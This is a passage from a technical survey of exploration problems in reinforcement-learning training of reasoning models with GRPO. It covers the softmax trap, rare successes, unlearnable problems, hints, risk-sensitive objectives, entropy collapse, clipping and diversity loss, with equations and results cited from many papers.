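The better method's advantage is about 200 times the shortcut's, but the push on it is only twice as large. If the two good methods each had a probability of one half, the push on the better one would be 0.1, 25 times its current value.

The shortcut has a positive push only because the bad method drags the average below 0.6. If the bad method has a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, at the shortcut's expense, the shortcut's push rises to 0.0078 and the better method's stays at about 0.0041. The better method's logit still goes up, but its probability falls, because the shortcut's logit goes up faster. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the general condition. With three options whose rewards are $r_1 > r_2 > r_3$, and a policy that almost always picks the second, the best option gains fastest only if

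$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_3} \ge \frac{r_2-r_3}{2(r_1-r_2)}$$

For the rewards in the example, the better method must be at least 0.75 times as probable as the bad one. This condition is much harder to meet when the shortcut is nearly as good as the best method. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the best option has to be four times as probable as the worst. Mei and Osband started a policy on those rewards with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The policy moved towards the second-best option and took more than 7,000 updates to escape, even without sampling noise.

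Softmax policies do reach the best option eventually if the updates are exact. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves, for a suitable step size, that the gap between the best reward and the policy's average after t updates is at most

$$\frac{5}{t\,c_t^2}$$

where $c_t$ is the lowest probability that the best option has had so far. If that probability never drops below 0.1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after 5,000 updates. If it drops to 0.01, the guarantee takes 500,000. This is an upper limit on the gap, and a policy may improve much sooner, but cases of very slow escape do exist. Working on policies that learn from logged data, *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) constructs one in which gradient ascent stays at least 0.9 below the best reward for a number of updates proportional to the number of available actions.

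A real run doesn't follow the average push, because it learns from a limited number of samples. In the first example, groups of 16 rollouts come out as follows:

| What the group contains | Share of groups | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shortcut | 72% | None |
| The bad method but not the better one | 13% | Strengthens the shortcut |
| The better method | 15% | Strengthens the better method |

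85% of groups never sample the better method, and those groups either leave the model unchanged or reinforce the shortcut over the bad method. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, one bad rollout among 15 shortcuts strengthens the shortcut exactly as much as one better rollout would weaken it. The first group that changes the model favours the shortcut 46% of the time. A run can therefore drift towards the shortcut by chance, even though the expected update favours the better method.

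### Groups with no signal

Only groups that contain both right and wrong answers teach the policy anything. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

When p is small, this is nearly the chance of at least one success, so a problem with a 1% success rate gives a mixed group of 16 about 15% of the time. So does a problem with a 99% success rate. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems* (2026) deals with the second case, in which the model has nearly mastered its training problems and rarely makes a mistake it could learn from.

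As training goes on, more problems become too easy, and each batch contains fewer useful groups. Yu and colleagues address this in *DAPO* with dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and draws more problems until the batch is full. This keeps the amount of useful data in each update steady, but it doesn't create any for the hardest problems. At a success rate of 0.1%, the software would generate about 63 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, for each group it keeps. In practice, the batch fills with problems the model already solves some of the time. *POPE* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop in which the model sharpens on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

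Measurements on real training problems roughly fit this account. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a problem, so the model should learn the most when p is near one half. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measured how much the success rate on a problem had risen by the next time it came up in training. Problems that the model had solved between one and six times in eight attempts gained 16 to 18 percentage points, while those at the two extremes gained 5 and 2 points. Gains in the middle range varied less than p(1 − p) predicts. This is encouraging for hard problems, since those solved once in eight attempts gained about as much as those solved four times.

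### How many successes does a run need?

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a run needs before the model adopts a rare method, which the chance of a first success doesn't determine. Their paper, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, used a puzzle world where they controlled everything the model had learned beforehand. An agent has to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, to leave a room. It has two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed key produces the same message in either case.

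If 5% of locks have changed, one failure with the key raises the probability that this lock has changed to 21%, a second raises it to 57%, and a third to 87%. With one try left, the hammer is more likely to work than the key once that probability passes 44%. An ideal agent therefore tries the key twice, then switches to the hammer if both tries fail.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written-out games. They controlled how often the model saw the switch at the right moment by changing how the players in those games behaved. The frequency ranged from once in 23 decisions made after two failures to once in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, without a KL penalty or dividing advantages by the standard deviation.

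Each of the nine test rules paired an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. When the switch appeared in one in 23 decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups succeeded. When it appeared in one in 232 or fewer, all 90 runs failed, and training cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. This is the softmax trap again, because the key usually works and training keeps rewarding it.

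One number, which the researchers calculated before training, predicted fairly well which runs would succeed. It is the expected number of groups that contain at least one winning switch:

$$D = \sum_i n_i\left(1-(1-q_i)^G\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that the untrained policy switches and wins in one attempt at problem i, $n_i$ is the number of times the run shows that problem, and G is the group size. The researchers fitted a curve to 400 runs:

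$$P_{\text{success}} = 1-\exp\left(-e^{-5.75+3.47\log_{10} D}\right)$$

About 35 successful groups give even odds. With 10, about one run in ten succeeds, and with 80, about nine in ten.

This count explains why groups of 256 did worse than smaller groups. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256. A group with one winner already points towards the hammer, and further winners add little. Larger groups also mean fewer groups. With 256 attempts each, there are only 400 groups, and if one lock in 20 has changed, the hammer can win in only about 20 of them. When success is so rare that two winners almost never share a group, D is close to the total number of attempts times the chance of success, and group size hardly matters.

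With a budget of four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the one-in-232 switch that had seemed undiscoverable, and the formula had predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the formula predicts that half of the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original budget. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once also raised the number of successful runs, from one in ten to all ten. But splitting a fixed budget into eight fresh starts reduced the number of seeds with any success from nine in ten to three in ten, because each restart discarded earlier progress.

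Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then changed the training recipe in twelve ways and repeated seven of their tests, for 910 runs including those with the original recipe. In every case, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser raised the threshold to two to three times as many successful groups, and a strong KL penalty raised it to about one and a half times as many.

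The figure of 35 is specific to this toy setting. The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and all the rules shared one pattern, so success with any lock could teach the model to make the switch for every other lock. When the researchers left the runs with lower learning rates out of the fit, the curve failed to predict their results. They also tried the puzzles on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it did too poorly on them for the researchers to run reinforcement learning.

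### The Matthew Effect in language models

Full-size language models show a similar gap between problems they sometimes solve and problems they never solve. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) grouped the 30 questions of the AIME 2025 competition by how well a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did on them before reinforcement learning. The hard questions were those it failed in all 32 attempts. It solved the medium questions 3.8% of the time on average, and the easy ones 22.7%. Training raised the overall average, mostly because the model went from sometimes solving the easy questions to usually solving them. After training, it still failed most of the hard questions in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew Effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

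Thirty questions is a small sample, and the model may have been able to solve the hard ones occasionally. A model that solves a question 2% of the time will fail 32 attempts in a row about half the time. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found the same winner-take-all pattern on several mathematics benchmarks and attributes it to training on the policy's own samples. *What Outcome RL Buys* also identifies the first success as the bottleneck. Its base model solved 24% of a set of hard training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Raising the length limit to 16,000 tokens increased this to 44%, so part of the difficulty was that the shorter limit cut off long derivations.

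In the puzzle world, a success with one lock helped with all the others, but that kind of transfer did not appear here. On 60 hard problems that training revisited, the average success rate rose from 10% to 28%, while the other 293 hard problems and a separate test set did not improve. Training on a teacher model's derivations raised the success rate on the problems they covered from 12% to 59%, but again did not help with similar problems. The researchers note that some benefit may have gone to problems the model already solved occasionally.

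In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which moves become more likely when a model is trained with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran GRPO on puzzles, rewarding a rollout only if every move was right. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred.

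Shen and colleagues measured this on puzzles that the model had never trained on, so the extra probability for wrong moves must have spread from other positions, probably ones where similar moves had worked. The familiar move on a hard puzzle is thus like the key in a game where the lock has changed. Single-attempt accuracy rose, but pass@16 improved little for the larger models, and the next section discusses that loss of variety.

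Other experiments show that training can overcome this barrier. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested a model on held-out problems of increasing difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, the model practically never produced a complete solution to the hardest ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After training, 16 attempts were reliably enough. Performance can also improve late and suddenly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that hard coding problems can need hundreds or even thousands of steps each before performance jumps, and that a large mixed training set dilutes the signal because the model sees each problem so rarely. If performance on hard problems isn't improving, the run may therefore not have had enough successes yet.

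Which problems improve seems to depend less on luck than the toy world suggests. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared eighteen runs from two base models and found that independent runs from the same base model tended to fix the same problems, while the problems fixed differed between the two base models. The results of one existing trained checkpoint predicted the gains better than any measure of difficulty taken before training. One would expect this if the base model's success rates largely decide the outcome and only problems near the threshold depend on chance.

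### When correct answers are not enough

A model can fail to learn a problem even with a steady supply of correct rollouts. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, they ran each experiment three times and counted only problems that were classified the same way in all three runs.

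| Share of hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No correct rollout in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

Among the hard problems that did produce correct rollouts, roughly half stayed unlearned.

Chen and colleagues tested whether some problems were unlearnable because they had fewer successes. They gave every problem exactly one correct and seven incorrect rollouts per update, reusing earlier successes when the model produced no new ones. This slowed learning on the learnable problems but did not make the others learnable. Training on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64 rollouts did not raise performance on them to the level of the learnable ones, and neither did fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model. Correct rollouts for the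 unlearnable problems were no less probable than those for other problems, and clipping affected them no more often. Loosening the clipping range or removing the KL penalty made no difference.

The unlearnable problems differed from the easy ones in the direction of their updates. The researchers computed the gradient from the correct rollouts of 100 problems of each type and measured how closely the gradients aligned. Gradients from easy problems pointed in similar directions, so training on one helped with the rest, while each unlearnable problem's gradient pointed in its own direction. Many correct rollouts for the unlearnable problems contained incoherent or wrong steps that happened to end in the right answer, and reinforcing those steps doesn't help with other problems. In longer runs, accuracy on some unlearnable problems suddenly improved while accuracy on other problems fell, which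 suggests memorisation.

Counting successful groups therefore works best when the successes come from the method that the model is supposed to learn. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, make this condition precise. In their model, a chain of thought is a series of S choices among fixed skills, such as adding two digits or copying one. The policy already has the skills and has to learn which to use at each step, with only the final answer checked. For each skill j at step s, they define the task-advantage ratio:

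$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{skill } j \text{ at step } s)}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{another skill at step } s)}$$

If the policy trains only on rollouts with correct answers, the expected change in the skill's logit is proportional to

$$P(\text{skill } j \mid \text{correct answer})\,\big(1-P(\text{skill } j)\big)\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho_{s,j}}\right)$$

A skill becomes more probable if $\rho$ is above 1 and less probable if $\rho$ is below 1. The checker scores only the final answer, but a correct step still becomes more probable if it makes a correct answer more likely.

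Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the correct chain with high probability if, at every step, the correct skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, and this remains true as the policy improves. The number of updates this takes grows with $S^2$, up to a logarithmic factor, so a chain twice as long needs about four times as many. The number also grows as the initial probability of the correct skills falls.

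Arithmetic probably meets this condition. If a model recovers from a given wrong step half the time, the correct step has a ratio of 2 however long the chain is. A parity problem shows the opposite extreme. The input is a string of d values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The policy goes through the string and decides whether to include each value. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so the right decision about one value helps only when all the other decisions are right as well. For a policy that starts by choosing at random,

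$$\rho = 1+\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}$$

With 20 values, a correct decision raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to about 50.0001%. That difference is too small to detect with any practical number of rollouts, and training time can grow exponentially with d.

A weak base model can also make the correct skill look worse than the wrong one. In another of Barzilai and colleagues' examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model has to write two more digits. The checker accepts "1 1" after either prompt and "2 2" only after the prompt 1. Always writing 1 is therefore always right, and always writing 2 is right half the time. If the model writes 1 with probability q at each step, its average success rate is

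$$\frac{q^2+(1-q)^2}{2}+\frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{3q^2-2q+1}{2}$$

This curve is lowest at q = 1/3. A model that starts above that point climbs to a success rate of 100%. One that starts at q = 0.2 has a success rate of 36% and improves by writing 1 less often, until it settles at 50%. Its reward rises throughout training, so someone watching the reward would not notice the problem. Unlearnable problems may trap models in the same way, since flawed reasoning that often reaches the right answer lowers the ratio for sound reasoning. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure the ratio.

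### More attempts on hard problems

The count of successful groups is a direct reason to spend more of the training budget on hard problems. Noukhovitch proposes a method called Never Give Up to counter the Matthew Effect, and applies it to mathematics and code. A method that persists with hard problems has to handle stale data, because the policy keeps changing while the software waits for a success.

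Training only on hard problems has other drawbacks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that it did little to improve accuracy on those problems, even in long runs. With prolonged training, the model lost the ability to solve easy problems, and its single-attempt accuracy fell. In the same study, however, training only on hard problems could raise pass@k and help with other hard problems. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* also reports a notable gain in pass@k from concentrating on problems with a low initial success rate. Keeping some easy problems in the mixture should limit the forgetting, but it leaves fewer rollouts for the hard ones.

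Replay, which means saving successful rollouts and training on them again, avoids wasting the few that appear. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, it raised the final success rate on revisited problems only from 28% to 31%, and it failed on Chen and colleagues' unlearnable problems. Replay reuses solutions the policy has already found, so it can't produce a first success.

### Partial solutions and easier versions

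Starting from a partial solution makes a first success much more likely. In the earlier example of 20 decisions, each of which the model gets right half the time, supplying the first 15 raises its chance of success from about one in a million to one in 32. *QuestA* (2025) adds part of a known solution to the prompt as a hint. It also proves that if the model gives every correct solution to every problem a probability below some threshold δ, then with about 1/δ rollouts there is a substantial chance that training never changes the model. For a single problem with a success rate of δ, that chance is about 37%. With suitable hints, the number of rollouts needed depends instead on the higher success rate that the hints produce.

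*POPE* likewise has the model continue from a short opening of a human-written solution. For problems that are too easy, the saturated-problems study instead starts rollouts from the opening of a failed attempt, so that instructive mistakes become more common. These methods need existing solutions or failures, and the model must still learn to solve problems without the opening.

*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a hint to a problem only when every rollout has failed. The most useful hints named the knowledge needed without giving away the answer or the steps. Hints the model wrote itself worked, but hints from a stronger model worked better.

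Another option is to make the answer easier to find. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model had failed 64 times in a row, on which ordinary GRPO achieved little or nothing, and rewrote them in more constrained formats such as multiple choice. Accuracy rose, and fine-tuning on the successful rollouts also improved accuracy on the original open-ended problems. However, a multiple-choice format can reward guesses. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed easier instances into a graph-search task on which a model had earned no reward, and the model then learned the task. The easier instances must use the same skill, and *RL Grokking Recipe* found that loosely related problems can fail to help.

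### Changing the objective

The training rule can also give rare successes more weight. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward on each problem with

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

where the expectation is over the policy's outputs. As β approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. As β grows, it approaches the best reward that the policy can obtain, so the objective is risk-seeking. In a group of G rollouts, the advantage becomes

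$$\hat A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}-1\right)$$

Suppose a model solves one problem in 1 of 16 rollouts and another in 8 of 16. Under the ordinary objective, without division by the standard deviation, the absolute advantages for the harder problem add up to 23% of those for the easier one. With β = 2, they add up to 70%.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit with 100 options, starting the policy close to an option with a reward of 0.6 when the best option had a reward of 1.0. The policy stayed at 0.6 when β was below 4 and reached 1.0 when β was 4 or more, though very large values slowed learning. They also trained five language models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, where the method improved pass@k and either maintained or improved pass@1.

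For right-or-wrong rewards and a large β, the objective is approximately

$$J_\beta \approx 1+\frac{\log p}{\beta}$$

so maximising it amounts to maximising the log-likelihood of a correct answer. The gradient of log p is the ordinary gradient divided by p, which gives a problem with a 1% success rate 100 times its usual weight. An average of log p over problems has no trap in Barzilai and colleagues' two-prompt example. Always writing 2 would send p for the second prompt to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity, and the gradient favours writing 1 from every starting point. But the extra weight applies equally to a lucky guess, and when all the rollouts in a group fail, every advantage is still zero.

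Mei and Osband instead multiply each term of the update by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the option's advantage times its surprisal, $-\log \pi_a$. Rare successes keep most of their weight while rare failures lose most of theirs, so failures no longer reinforce the shortcut. In the limiting version, which drops every option with a below-average reward, the push on the shortcut in the opening example changes from +0.002 to −0.004, while the push on the better method stays at +0.004. For that version, they prove that the time to escape the shortcut grows only logarithmically with how much less likely the best option is than the shortcut.

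The proof assumes that each situation has its own logits, but in a language model all situations share the same weights. Mei and Osband construct an example with shared weights in which the method gets stuck. The method still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary policy gradient in a test with a small neural network and images of handwritten digits.

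## Why does training narrow what the model tries?

When training makes a successful rollout more probable, it makes the alternatives less probable. Over a run, the policy usually comes to write similar outputs each time, so it finds fewer new solutions to reinforce. Verma describes this as a feedback loop that leaves the model confident but no longer learning. Some of the narrowing is part of learning, but some comes from the clipping rule and from continued training on problems the model already solves.

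### How success lowers entropy

Consider a step at which the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If only the likely token leads to the right answer, the expected update makes it likelier still, and entropy falls. If only the rare token does, probability moves the other way and entropy rises. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a formula. If an update changes the logit of each option a by $\Delta\theta_a$, entropy changes by approximately

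$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi_a,\ \Delta\theta_a\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the logits that rise most belong to options that are already likely. The expected push on a logit is the option's probability times its advantage, as in the softmax trap, so with a step size of η this becomes

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi_a,\ \pi_a A_a\big)$$

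In the example, with rewards of 1 and 0, the covariance is 0.036 if the likely token is right and −0.036 if the rare one is. In the second case, entropy rises until the rare token's probability passes one half, then falls as training continues, so a policy that learns a single right choice ends with low entropy in both cases.

The formula assumes small steps and separate logits for each situation. To check it on a real model, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and treated each whole rollout as one option. The covariance stayed positive throughout and closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's confident answers are usually right.

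*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes the fall in entropy as an imbalance between token updates that lower it and those that raise it. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) traces the imbalance to the model's confidence. Qwen3-4B-Base was consistently more confident in the rollouts that earned rewards, so the updates that lower entropy dominated.

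### The link between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. In each run, a curve with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

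$$R = b - a\,e^{H}$$

Since $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, accuracy rises linearly as that number falls towards one. Suppose a = 40 and b = 90, so that accuracy in percent is $90 - 40e^H$. Accuracy is then 36% at an entropy of 0.3 nats, 48% at 0.05 nats, and at most 50% when entropy reaches zero, so a run at 0.05 nats can gain only about 2 more percentage points.

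The constants depended on the model and its training data but not on which of three algorithms the researchers used. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

This precision applies to runs without entropy control. Cui and colleagues note that other studies using different models or off-policy data found different patterns. The fit also can't show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy, because the same updates change both. When Cui and colleagues kept entropy higher, they found no relation between its level and performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several algorithms on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and also found that their ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy.

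### How clipping holds back rare tokens

With the usual clipping limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has grown by 20% since sampling. A rare token reaches that point after a tiny absolute increase, while a likely one may never reach it.

| Probability when sampled | Pushes stop at (limit 0.2) | Pushes stop at (limit 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
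| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| 0.9 | Never (1.08 is impossible) | Never |

The limit resets with each batch of rollouts. If every batch raised a token's probability exactly to the limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches with a limit of 0.2 and 16 with a limit of 0.28. Real updates can overshoot the limit.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the upper and lower clipping limits affect entropy in opposite ways. This happens because language models usually give one token most of the probability at each position. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave a single token at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 training steps. A token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, can never hit an upper limit of 0.2, so at those positions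 the upper limit only blocks increases for unlikely tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower limit mostly stops unlikely tokens from becoming even less likely, which keeps entropy up.

To separate these effects from learning, Park and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with random rewards, which gave them nothing to learn. Entropy still fell, because the upper limit had a stronger effect than the lower limit when both were 0.2. In another test, they copied a partly trained model and changed only the clipping in the next update. Turning on the upper limit lowered entropy about three times as much as turning on the lower limit raised it.

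The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with real rewards, three times for each setting, and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks. Removing the upper limit increased pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5% and left single-attempt accuracy at about 38%. Removing the lower limit reduced pass@32 to 50.2%. But the extra variety from removing the upper limit made results less consistent on MATH-500, where the standard deviation of pass@32 across runs rose from 1.2 to 11.3 percentage points. Entropy still fell without the upper limit, so clipping is only part of the cause.

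### Raising the limit and restraining a few tokens

The best-known remedy is clip-higher, which Yu and colleagues introduced in *DAPO*. It raises only the upper limit, usually to 0.28, so that rare tokens in successful rollouts can gain more from each batch. Cui and colleagues go further and restrain the tokens that lower entropy most. They give each token i in a batch the score

$$c_i = \big(\log\pi_i - \overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big)$$

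where the bars mark averages over the batch. The score is high for a likely token with a high advantage. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.2% of tokens had an average score of 3.1, but the average over all tokens was only 0.003, because positive and negative scores nearly cancelled. That top 0.2% therefore contributed about twice the net total, which helps explain why restraining so few tokens can change the whole entropy curve.

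The first method, Clip-Cov, discards the updates from a random selection of high-scoring tokens, about 0.02% of the batch. The second, KL-Cov, penalises changes in the highest-scoring tokens' probabilities from their values at sampling. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
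| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Clip-higher helped early on, but its runs gradually became unstable and lost accuracy. Clip-Cov can also fail in longer training. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its outputs had grown to the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required box had fallen from 95% to 1%. Because almost every rollout failed, most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to restrain, so the model did not recover.

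### When entropy explodes

The traditional way to encourage exploration is an entropy bonus, which adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\alpha$ is a coefficient. Cui and colleagues found this method very sensitive to $\alpha$. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not improve on other methods. A KL penalty towards the reference model also steadied entropy, but it reduced accuracy.

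An entropy bonus can be dangerous partly because the vocabulary is so large. Suppose one token has all the probability at some step. Moving 1% to a single sensible alternative raises entropy by 0.056 nats. Spreading the same 1% evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 raises it by 0.175 nats, so the bonus is about three times as large for random tokens. In a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, a 1% chance of a random token at each step means about 100 random tokens per rollout. If these make every rollout in a group fail, the advantages are zero and only the bonus still updates the model.

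One answer is to adjust the entropy bonus's coefficient during the run. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a bonus that does this to keep entropy above a threshold, such as 0.2 nats or the model's entropy before training. This avoids choosing a fixed coefficient, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

### Variety in the final answers

Token entropy counts every difference in wording. A model can phrase one method in many ways and always give the same wrong answer, so high entropy doesn't guarantee useful exploration. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) instead counts distinct final answers, treating mathematically equivalent ones as the same.

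Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO and compared each with its unchanged base model, drawing the same number of samples from both. The trained model solved new training questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more. On questions it had not yet solved, the trained model also gave fewer distinct answers than the base model.

The loss of variety on unsolved questions is surprising because these questions produce no reward signal. If the questions were independent, training would leave the model's answers to unsolved ones unchanged. The loss must therefore have spread from the solved questions through the shared weights. The runs also included a KL penalty, but that doesn't explain the loss because it pulls the model back towards the base model's variety.

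Giving a bonus for rare chains of thought would be hopeless, since almost every chain is unique. Final answers are much easier to count. Even with a large sampling budget, Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. Their most successful method for raising accuracy adds a bonus in proportion to

$$b = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right) - b_0$$

where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. With $b_0 = 0.5$, an answer that has appeared once earns 0.5, one that has appeared four times earns nothing, and one that has appeared 100 times loses 0.4. The bonus changes only the reasoning tokens, so the model can't collect it simply by attaching an odd answer to the same derivation. It is switched off when every rollout in the group is correct.

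Without the subtraction, the bonus helped the model solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve test scores. The researchers suspect that rewarding repeated visits to wrong answers harms generalisation. Another version penalises repeated answers within a group. It raised the number of distinct answers in eight rollouts from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions, but left it at 2.3 on solved ones. This version kept more variety at the end of training than the first, but solved fewer training questions.

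A simplified model shows what the small number of answers contributes. Suppose there are K possible chains of thought but only m final answers, and the reward depends only on the answer. If learning about one chain also teaches the policy about others with the same answer, an algorithm can limit the total reward it loses over T attempts to the order of

$$\sqrt{mT\log T}$$

which does not depend on K. Without that sharing, the loss can grow with every attempt until T reaches about K, which is far too large for any real run. The method also needs tasks with few possible answers, so it does not carry over directly to proofs or long programs.

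### Too much training on solved problems

Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that most updates go to problems where the model has little left to discover. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the gain in pass@k from a small increase in p is proportional to

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

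At k = 256, this is about 198 when p is 0.001 but practically zero when p is 0.125. A problem that the model solves once in eight rollouts therefore probably already has a pass@256 near 100%. Further training can help the model solve it more reliably but can hardly raise pass@256.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have preserved more variety with almost no loss of accuracy.

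In a further experiment, each run trained only on problems with a particular number of successes in eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes could lower it. Penalising failed rollouts moves probability to outputs the model has not tried. This works only if the algorithm keeps a negative signal when every rollout fails, and GRPO removes that signal by subtracting the group average.

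The researchers turned this into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k and skips those that could add very little.

| Method | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

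The method gives up some single-attempt accuracy to keep the variety. Its ten-point gain over the base model on AIME 2025 amounts to three questions out of 30. All the experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and one training set.

### Losing whole strategies

A model may lose one method of solving a problem while still wording another method in many ways. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) defines a strategy as a set of rollouts that training strengthens or weakens together. On MATH-500, rollouts that used the same recognisable method were much more closely linked in this way than rollouts that used different methods.

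Their theory explains sudden late collapses as a conflict between two results. The first is that, under certain assumptions about step size and output length, GRPO and two related algorithms will very probably put almost all of a problem's probability on one strategy. The second is that the number of strategies a model can still use must be at least of the order of

$$m\,N^{P-\gamma}$$

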